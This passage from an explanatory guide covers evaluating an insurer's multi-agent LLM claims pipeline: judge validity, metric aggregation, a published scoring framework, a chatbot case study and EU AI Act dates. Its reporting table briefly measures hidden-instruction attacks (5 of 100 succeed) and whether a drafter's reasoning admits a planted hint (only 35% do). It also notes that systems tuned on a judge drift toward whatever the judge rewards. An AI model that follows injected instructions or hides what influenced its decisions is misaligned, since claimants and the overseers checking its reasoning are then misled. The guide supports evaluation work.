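Choosing the right target is a matter of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of construct validity. The insurer could check its clarity score for four of them as follows.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | A check on the clarity score |
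|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers all important parts of the property | The criterion includes the reasons, the amount and how to appeal |
| Convergent | The score agrees with other measures of the same property | Claimants can correctly explain the letters that score well |
| Discriminant | The score is distinct from measures of other properties | Long letters don't score well just for being long |
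| Predictive | The score anticipates later results | Fewer claimants phone to ask what a high-scoring letter means |

Bean and colleagues used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

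Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently code a sample of 46 papers, and the reviewers' average chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52. The team also used GPT-4o mini to screen out irrelevant papers, after testing it on 50 papers with human labels. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, but a figure as low as 16% for statistical testing leaves little doubt about the general problem.

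Their recommendations include defining the property and its parts, keeping unrelated skills out of the test, sampling tasks that represent real use, and studying the errors. These steps don't guarantee validity, but they let a reader see where a claim goes beyond what was tested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 existing benchmarks.

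### Comparing a metric with people

Researchers usually check an automated judge by comparing its scores with human scores on the same sample. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts rated the groundedness of 50 answers, and their scores correlated at 0.96. Scores from a judge using the Ragas metric correlated with each expert's at above 0.77. The paper treats that as strong agreement, and it may be enough for comparing averages. But a correlation of 0.77 accounts for only about 60% of the variation in an expert's scores, so it is weak support for decisions about individual answers. Correlation also doesn't detect a consistent bias, since a judge that rated every answer 0.2 too high could still correlate perfectly with the experts.

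Results on one task may not carry over to another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tested 20 answers to questions that the supplied sources covered only in part. Ragas gave all 20 less than full marks. This matched the hand labels on the 15 answers with unsupported claims but not on the five without any, so its kappa is zero. The paper's own judge agreed with the hand labels on 19. The paper doesn't treat the result as a fault in Ragas, which wasn't designed for questions where the right response is to withhold part of the answer. Such questions are common for an insurer whose search often misses a clause.

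A metric can agree with people's ratings for the wrong reason. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics from four libraries with two people's ratings of a telecoms company's question-answering system. One metric that is supposed to measure only the quality of the document search had a correlation of almost 0.7 with the ratings of the final answers. Brabant thinks this correlation may partly reflect how easy each question is. A metric that measured only easiness would also agree with people's ratings, because easy questions tend to get good answers, but it would give every system the same score. Evaluators can check for this problem by having people rate answers from at least two systems to the same questions, then seeing whether the metric gives the higher score to the answer people prefer.

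People's labels can also correct a judge's average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a correction, with confidence intervals that reflect uncertainty about the judge. The basic formula is:

true rate = (judge's rate − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the share of clear letters that the judge calls clear, and f is the share of unclear letters that it calls clear. In the insurer's sample, h is 145 / 160 ≈ 0.91 and f is 25 / 40 ≈ 0.63. If the judge then calls 80% of next month's letters clear, the corrected rate is about 62%.

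However, the insurer estimated f from only 40 letters. The true value could easily be 0.50 or 0.75, which would make the corrected rate 0.74 or 0.32 respectively. The correction shows how little the insurer has learned from its scores, but it can't make a weak judge precise. Labelling more of the unclear letters would help most, and a better judge would help further.

### Several judges, intervals and ranges

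Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same data and reporting the range of results, here 69.7% to 82.6%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't replace this range because it covers only sampling error, and the choice of classifier made a far larger difference. The 95% intervals were 68.8–70.6% for Sonnet and 81.9–83.3% for the combined method. Both are narrow because the sample is large, and there is a wide gap between them.

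How informative a range is depends on the classifiers that produced it. Two judges with the same blind spot agree closely even when both are wrong, as the insurer's two reviewers did. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* acknowledges this limit, since both of its judges came from the same model family. Judges from different suppliers are a better test, and a few dozen human labels are better still. If one figure in a wide range measures what the insurer asked about and another doesn't, averaging them would be a mistake.

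Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone relies on a judge. Under their proposal, the evaluator reports kappa alongside raw agreement, swaps the order of answers, repeats each judgment at least three times, and tests the judge on at least two benchmarks of different kinds. If the judge is highly repeatable, the evaluator also confirms that its position bias is below 0.10. These checks suit a judge that compares pairs of answers. The insurer would need to adapt them for a judge that scores letters one at a time, replacing the order swap with harmless changes to the letter.

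### Damaging the property on purpose

A metric that measures groundedness should give a lower score when someone makes an answer less grounded. Evaluators can test this without human ratings, because they know which version is worse. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) has a model damage texts to several known degrees, then checks whether a metric's scores track the damage. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) similarly ranks several answers to each question from best to worst.

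*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compares search methods, but its results also show clearly how an automated metric can fail. GPT-4o mini answered 250 biomedical questions with retrieved passages and again without any. DeepEval's faithfulness score rose from about 0.90 with passages to 0.98 without them, because the answers then had no sources to contradict. If the metric had required support for each statement, answers without sources would have scored close to zero. The insurer's faithfulness score could therefore improve even if its policy search failed on every claim.

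Evaluators need to test a metric with changes that shouldn't change the score, as well as with damage that should lower it. The word count from the start of this reference would pass a damage test, because it falls when someone deletes the reasons from a letter, but it doesn't measure explainability. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines reversals of meaning with changes of layout, wording and length, and *AutoMetrics* (2025) tests its generated metrics on both worsened and equally good versions.

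*MAWILE* (2026) reports the results as three rates. Suppose the insurer tests its clarity judge this way:

| Change to the letters | What the insurer counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Labels that change on a rerun | 10 of 200 (0.05) |
| Harmless rewording | Labels that change | 24 of 200 (0.12) |
| Removal of the main reason | Ratings that fall | 70 of 100 (0.70) |

Rewording the letters changes more of the judge's labels than rerunning it on the same text does, so its ratings depend on style as well as clarity. The judge also does not lower its rating for 30 letters after their main reason is removed.

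When a judge is tested on deliberately damaged text, the damage has to affect what the metric measures. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) use agents to design tests for each judge from its criterion, then check that each edited text has the intended change. But a deleted reason is a crude fault, and as with planted errors in failure attribution, a judge may catch it and still miss the vague or slightly wrong reasons that a drafter writes on its own.

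### What happens when systems are trained on the metric

A metric can pass all these checks and later lose its value because people use it to improve the system. Bean and colleagues explain that when many developers try to raise their scores on a popular benchmark, the methods that suit its particular tasks survive. Scores keep rising, but they measure the wider skill less well.

The same thing can happen inside one company without any model training. Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally good versions of the drafter's instructions, and each version's clarity score has a standard error of 0.025. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 0.05 above its true rate, so instructions with a true rate of 0.85 will appear to reach 0.90. Scoring that version again on new letters removes this overestimate.

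Testing on new letters doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the judge favours numbered lists, versions that produce them will win on any set of letters, whether or not claimants find the lists clearer. Training a model on the judge's scores makes the problem worse, because training tries far more variations than an engineer could and reinforces whatever the judge rewards. The models that improved on one faithfulness test but only sometimes on others may be a mild case of this.

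The insurer can detect whether changes to the drafter are only raising the judge's scores by having adjusters label a fresh sample of drafts after each round of changes. If the judge's pass rate rises from 85% to 95% while the adjusters' stays at 80%, the drafts fit the judge's criteria better but are no better by the adjusters' standard. A second judge, from another supplier and with differently worded criteria, also helps if engineers never use it for tuning. Once they start choosing versions by its scores, the insurer will need a third judge as an independent check.

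## Combining the measures into a decision about one pipeline

The insurer now has more than a dozen measurements of its pipeline. Its managers would like a single score to help them decide whether the pipeline can send letters without an adjuster checking them.

### Averaging the scores

A weighted average is the simplest way to get one:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on measure i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the insurer gives equal weight to trace coverage (0.90), groundedness (0.75), simulatability gain (0.30) and the ratio for reworded claims (0.90). The average is 2.85 / 4 ≈ 0.71.

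An engineer then proposes the hint test as a better measure of explainability than simulatability gain. A broad keyword search finds that the drafter's reasoning mentions the adjuster's opinion on 32 of the 40 claims where the hint changed the decision, a mention rate of 0.80. With this figure in place of the gain, the average rises to 3.35 / 4 ≈ 0.84, although the pipeline is exactly the same. The insurer has other options too:

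| Measure of explainability | Score | Average of all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability gain | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Share of hints that the reasoning credits | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Share of hints that the reasoning mentions | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gain divided by 0.37, the best that Mayne and colleagues found | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| None | – | 0.85 |

The insurer gets its highest average by not measuring explainability at all.

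These scores all range from 0 to 1, but they don't share a scale. A trace coverage of 0.30 would mean most of the record was missing, whereas a gain of 0.30 is fairly close to the best any tested model achieved. An average also lets a good result cancel a bad one. If trace coverage rose from 0.90 to 1.00 and groundedness fell from 0.75 to 0.65, the average would stay the same, although the letters would contain 160 more unsupported statements. A geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product) gives low scores more influence, but switching from the gain to the mention rate would still raise that mean from 0.65 to 0.83.

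An average can help track one system over time if the formula stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, predictability and robustness equally in their overall reliability score. They call such choices subjective and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter most for their application.

### Minimums and vetoes

A profile lists the results separately, so a bad result stays visible even when the others are good. To decide from a profile, the insurer can set a minimum for each important result, or treat some results as vetoes, so that one sufficiently bad figure rules out the pipeline regardless of the others.

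Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average because rare, serious failures disappear in it. Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the pipeline sends a claimant's medical history to the wrong person on 2 of 200 claims, and each breach has a severity of 1. The safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Even if this score is reported separately, a minimum of 0.95 would not catch the breaches. The insurer would do better to limit the number of serious breaches, possibly to zero.

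How high the minimums should be depends on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly want something like the graded certification used in aviation and car safety, where the required evidence grows with the harm a failure could cause.

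Minimums also have to allow for chance. If the insurer requires an accuracy of 0.90, a pipeline whose true accuracy is exactly 0.90 will pass on roughly half of all test sets. Requiring the whole 95% interval to be above 0.90 is much stricter, since a pipeline would need 187 right decisions out of 200. Each extra minimum also gives a good pipeline another chance to fail by bad luck. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each of seven independent minimums, it will meet all seven only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time. It makes sense to set minimums only for results that would change the decision, and to set them before anyone sees the scores.

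### Bands and overrides in a published framework

Raza and colleagues' September 2026 framework combines a profile with vetoes. Its eight dimensions are capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators score each test in its own units and convert the score to a band from 0 to 4. The table shows the default cut-offs for rates.

| Band | Meaning | Higher is better | Lower is better |
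|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Excellent | 0.80 or more | Below 0.05 |
| 3 | Good | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 2 | Adequate | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 1 | Below expectations | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0 | Unacceptable | Below 0.20 | 0.40 or more |

Other conversions cover continuous errors, costs compared with a budget, rankings against other systems, and measures with a target range, such as refusal rate. A system should refuse most unsafe requests but very few safe ones.

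Every score needs a bootstrap confidence interval. To compute one, software draws a new sample of the same size from the test items, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and repeats the process many times. The width of the interval depends on which items are resampled. If the insurer resamples its 1,600 statements, the interval for groundedness runs from about 0.73 to 0.77, all within band 3. But if the 400 unsupported statements make up the whole of 50 letters, statements in the same letter are supported or unsupported together, so the insurer should resample letters. The interval then runs from about 0.69 to 0.81, and the true value could be in band 3 or band 4.

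If no test applies to a dimension, the evaluator marks it "N/A" instead of zero. This is fair to a system that nobody could test on that dimension, but readers need to see which dimensions are marked N/A, because leaving out one where the system scores poorly can raise its average.

Three overrides take priority over the ordinary bands:

- If at least 40% of a benchmark's items were in the model's training data, the evaluator withdraws that benchmark's score.
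- If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band is 0, and the evaluator flags the system as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions.
- If an agent gets confirmation for fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its oversight band can't be higher than 1.

Suppose the insurer treats every letter as a high-impact action, and adjusters approve 150 of the 200 before they go out. The rate of 0.75 would normally put oversight in band 3, but the third override reduces it to band 1.

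Raza and colleagues provide no default weights for combining the dimensions. Anyone who needs a summary must declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. Evaluators also submit their settings and original scores as evidence. An independent evaluator reviews each submission, and another reruns a 2% sample.

These procedures are sensible, but the cut-offs are harder to defend. The framework rates a groundedness of 0.80 as "excellent", even though that would allow 320 unsupported statements in the insurer's 200 letters. For systems that handle images or sound, it scores the share of claims that the source doesn't support. A quarter of the insurer's statements are unsupported, which rates as "good" when scored as a groundedness of 0.75 but would rate as "below expectations" when scored as an unsupported share of 0.25. The researchers describe the cut-offs as defaults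 that later versions may revise, and say the framework still needs validation in real deployments.

The framework also does not yet cover the insurer's whole pipeline, because Raza and colleagues have defined its multi-agent measures but not put them into operation. The insurer could assign bands to each agent and to the final letters, but not to how well the reviewer contains the drafter's errors.

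### What the insurer should report

| Question | Result | Counts behind it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the decisions right? | Accuracy 0.70 (0.64 to 0.76) | 140 of 200 claims | Which claims it gets right on every run |
| Can someone reconstruct a run? | Trace coverage 0.90 | 2,160 of 2,400 events | How many gaps fall in wrong decisions |
| Do the sources support the letters? | Groundedness 0.75 | 1,200 of 1,600 statements | How many letters are fully supported |
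| Do the reasons help people predict decisions? | Simulatability gain 0.30 | Right predictions rise from 70% to 79% | Whether another model's reasons would help as much |
| Do the reasons disclose a planted hint? | Credit rate 0.35 (0.20 to 0.50) | 14 of 40 switched decisions | Whether they disclose other influences |
| Do decisions survive rewording? | Ratio 0.90 | 140 right before, 126 after, 34 outcomes changed | How many outcomes would change without rewording |
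| Does confidence match accuracy? | Calibration error 0.05 | 80 of 100 right at a confidence of 0.9, 60 of 100 at 0.6 | Whether this holds for new kinds of claim |
| Does the reviewer stop errors? | Containment 0.30 | 24 of 80 wrong drafts | Which errors both agents miss |
| Do hidden instructions work? | Attack success 0.05 | 5 of 100 claims | What a persistent attacker could do |

This table gives the managers enough information to decide how to use the pipeline, which an average of 0.71 or 0.84 wouldn't. The pipeline got 60 of 200 claims wrong, and a quarter of the statements in its letters had no support, so it shouldn't send letters on its own. It might still save time as a drafting tool.

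If adjusters took over the 100 less certain claims, accuracy would rise to 180 / 200 = 0.90, because the adjusters' decisions count as correct here. But 20 wrong letters would still go out. If the managers won't accept that, adjusters have to approve every letter.

The insurer can resolve most of the unknowns in the last column at little expense, and it should do so before it buys another tool. It already has the traces and letters it needs to locate the gaps and count the fully supported letters, and it can get the missing baseline by running the unchanged claims a second time.

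Alongside the table, the insurer should give the version of each model and prompt, the rewordings and attacks it tried, and, for any score from a judge model, that model's agreement with adjusters. It should also list what it didn't test. Someone who disagrees with the managers' decision can then see which figure or minimum to challenge.

### What to measure again after a change

These results describe one version of the pipeline. After any change, the insurer should rerun the 200 claims and compare the outcomes claim by claim. It should then repeat the measurements that the change could affect.

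| Change | Measurements to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | Everything that depends on its output, including the tests of reasons, rewording and attacks | A more accurate model may be less consistent or give less honest reasons |
| Edited prompt | Accuracy, groundedness, rewording, attacks and that agent's stated reasons | A small edit can change many decisions |
| Agent added, removed or replaced | Trace coverage, containment and the accuracy of the whole pipeline | Errors can spread in new ways |
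| New policy edition or search tool | Retrieval, groundedness and accuracy, after updating the answer key | Decisions that used to be right may now be wrong |
| New judge model or criterion | The judge's agreement with adjusters, then the scores of old and new letters | A change in the judge can look like a change in the pipeline |

Trace coverage is easy to overlook when adding an agent. Suppose the insurer adds a second reviewer, which makes one model call and receives one message per claim. The 200 claims should now produce 2,800 events instead of 2,400. If the new reviewer logs nothing, coverage falls to 2,160 / 2,800 ≈ 0.77, but a dashboard that still divides by 2,400 will show 0.90.

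A pipeline's behaviour can change without anyone at the insurer editing it, for instance when a supplier updates a model or a database changes its format. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time. A small monthly sample will reveal only large changes. With 50 claims, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 0.70 extends about 13 percentage points in each direction.

### A chatbot built from trust requirements

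In *Addressing trust requirements*, Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues (2026) went through the whole process for a realistic product. The researchers, mostly from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, built a multi-agent chatbot that answers employees' human-resources questions, such as how many days of vacation they get.

The researchers first interviewed six employees of a multinational company and held a two-day workshop with five of its AI experts. All six interviewees considered reliability the most important condition for trust, and the experts preferred no answer to a wrong one. The researchers turned these views into requirements, from which they derived design choices and measures.

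| Requirement | Design choice | How they evaluated it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | One agent filters documents, another checks each answer, and the chatbot declines if no document is relevant enough | Faithfulness to the documents, correctness on employee records, and interviews |
| Transparency | Answers cite their sources | Answer relevancy and interviews |
| Low risk of bias | Answers use only the documents or records | Interviews |
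| Security | Left for later | Not evaluated |

The chatbot ran on Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers using DeepEval's metrics. The researchers asked ten simple questions 20 times each. They also used software to reword each question in nine ways and ran each of the ten versions five times. The table shows the average of the published scores for the ten questions, with the lowest question score in brackets.

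| Measure | Original wording | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.97 (0.816) | 0.93 (0.807) |
| Answer relevancy | 0.95 (0.860) | 0.88 (0.645) |
| Relevance of the retrieved text | 0.51 (0.276) | 0.47 (0.332) |

Answer relevancy fell most for the question about vacation days, from 0.860 to 0.645. The 0.645 average includes the original wording, so the nine rewordings alone probably averaged about 0.62. Most questions about employee records scored at least 0.97 for correctness, but "What is my monthly salary?" scored 0.640 because the chatbot sometimes gave the annual salary without explaining that it had no monthly figure.

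The paper's abstract is more favourable than its results. The abstract reports 11 interviews after people had tried the chatbot, endorsement by 9 of 11 participants, and scores of at least 0.86. According to the body of the paper, six of the 11 interviews took place before the chatbot existed. Five of the same employees returned to see a demonstration, and four of those five said they would use such a tool if it stayed accurate. Several scores were below 0.86.

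The transparency score had a more basic problem because it measured answer relevancy, which is whether an answer addresses the question, rather than whether users can see where the answer came from. In one case the judge gave an answer about vacation days only 0.50 because the answer named its source, although several interviewees valued such citations. An engineer who tuned the chatbot to raise this score might therefore have removed the citations.

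The researchers also didn't score how well the chatbot met the experts' main demand, that it decline to answer when it doesn't know. They asked six questions that the documents couldn't answer, but they assessed the refusals only through interviews. They checked the judge's low scores by hand but not its high ones, so they don't know how many wrong answers it accepted. The documents and employee records were invented. The study had no single-agent version for comparison, so it can't show that the extra agents helped.

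Still, Axetorn and colleagues publish enough detail for a reader to find these problems. Their table linking requirements to design choices is worth copying, with one column added for the measure and another for the evidence that the measure fits the requirement.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include certain uses in fields such as employment and education, and some AI in regulated products. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover the accuracy and robustness that a deployer can expect. A provider could meet these requirements even if the people affected by the output, such as claimants, don't understand it.

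Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Their systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups, and must resist attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical minimum, so if an insurer declared an accuracy of 0.70, the article would not establish whether that was appropriate. The Commission is left to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

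These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms the date for the separate transparency duties in Article 50.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Article 50, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
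| Articles 13 and 15 for stand-alone systems in listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 15 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every system in a listed field is high-risk. For insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a pipeline that decides claims for flooded kitchens is probably outside Articles 13 and 15. Those articles may still be a useful guide to what the insurer's customers and auditors will expect.

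Standards don't yet supply the missing numbers. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, 23894 covers how it manages risk, and 25059 names qualities to evaluate. Raza and colleagues observe that governance frameworks of this kind typically don't prescribe a unified set of metrics.

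Other groups have tried to make compliance with the law easier to check. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes yes-or-no checks, such as whether robustness tests have been completed and recorded. A pipeline that lost half its accuracy when inputs were reworded could still pass that check if the tests were on record. The unified framework maps its robustness and transparency dimensions to the Act's rules for general-purpose models, in Articles 53 and 55, not to Articles 13 and 15. Those rules apply mainly to the insurer's model suppliers, so good bands on these dimensions wouldn't show that the pipeline met the high-risk requirements.

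### When improving one property worsens another

Chen and colleagues compared full traces with outputs alone and found that detailed logs make failures easier to explain. Detailed logs also store private information, but there is less evidence about the harm to privacy. Interviewees in the chatbot study worried that the system could reveal personal data, but the experts postponed encryption and audit logs, so the study didn't test the conflict between logging and privacy.

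The insurer could test how much its attribution tool depends on personal details by running it on the 60 wrong decisions twice, first with full traces and then with placeholders instead of names, addresses and medical details. If the tool finds the right step about as often with placeholders, the insurer has little reason to keep those details in the engineers' logs. If it finds the right step much less often, the insurer can keep the original text in a separate store, as OpenTelemetry recommends, and set a deletion date.

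Caution also limits how much a pipeline can do. The chatbot declined to answer unless a document had a relevance score of at least 0.6. Axetorn and colleagues explain that a higher cut-off would block some valid answers, while a lower one would increase the risk of invented ones. Some interviewees accepted partial answers to broad questions if the chatbot flagged them as incomplete, but others worried about missing something important. The insurer faces the same choice when it decides how many claims to send to adjusters. Sending half of them raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 but leaves only half of the claims automated.

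Keeping strictly to the documents can make a system less flexible than the people it replaces. One interviewee said that human-resources staff sometimes grant exceptions, such as for a relative the policy doesn't list, so a chatbot that always follows the written rule may seem biased. Similarly, an insurer's letters could become better grounded while adjusters lose the chance to make reasonable exceptions.

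Choosing a model also involves a trade-off. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, while consistency often got worse. If the insurer moves its drafter to a larger model, fewer claimants may get a wrong decision, but two claimants with identical claims may be more likely to get different decisions. Averaging the two scores would hide that change, so the managers need to see both and decide which matters more.
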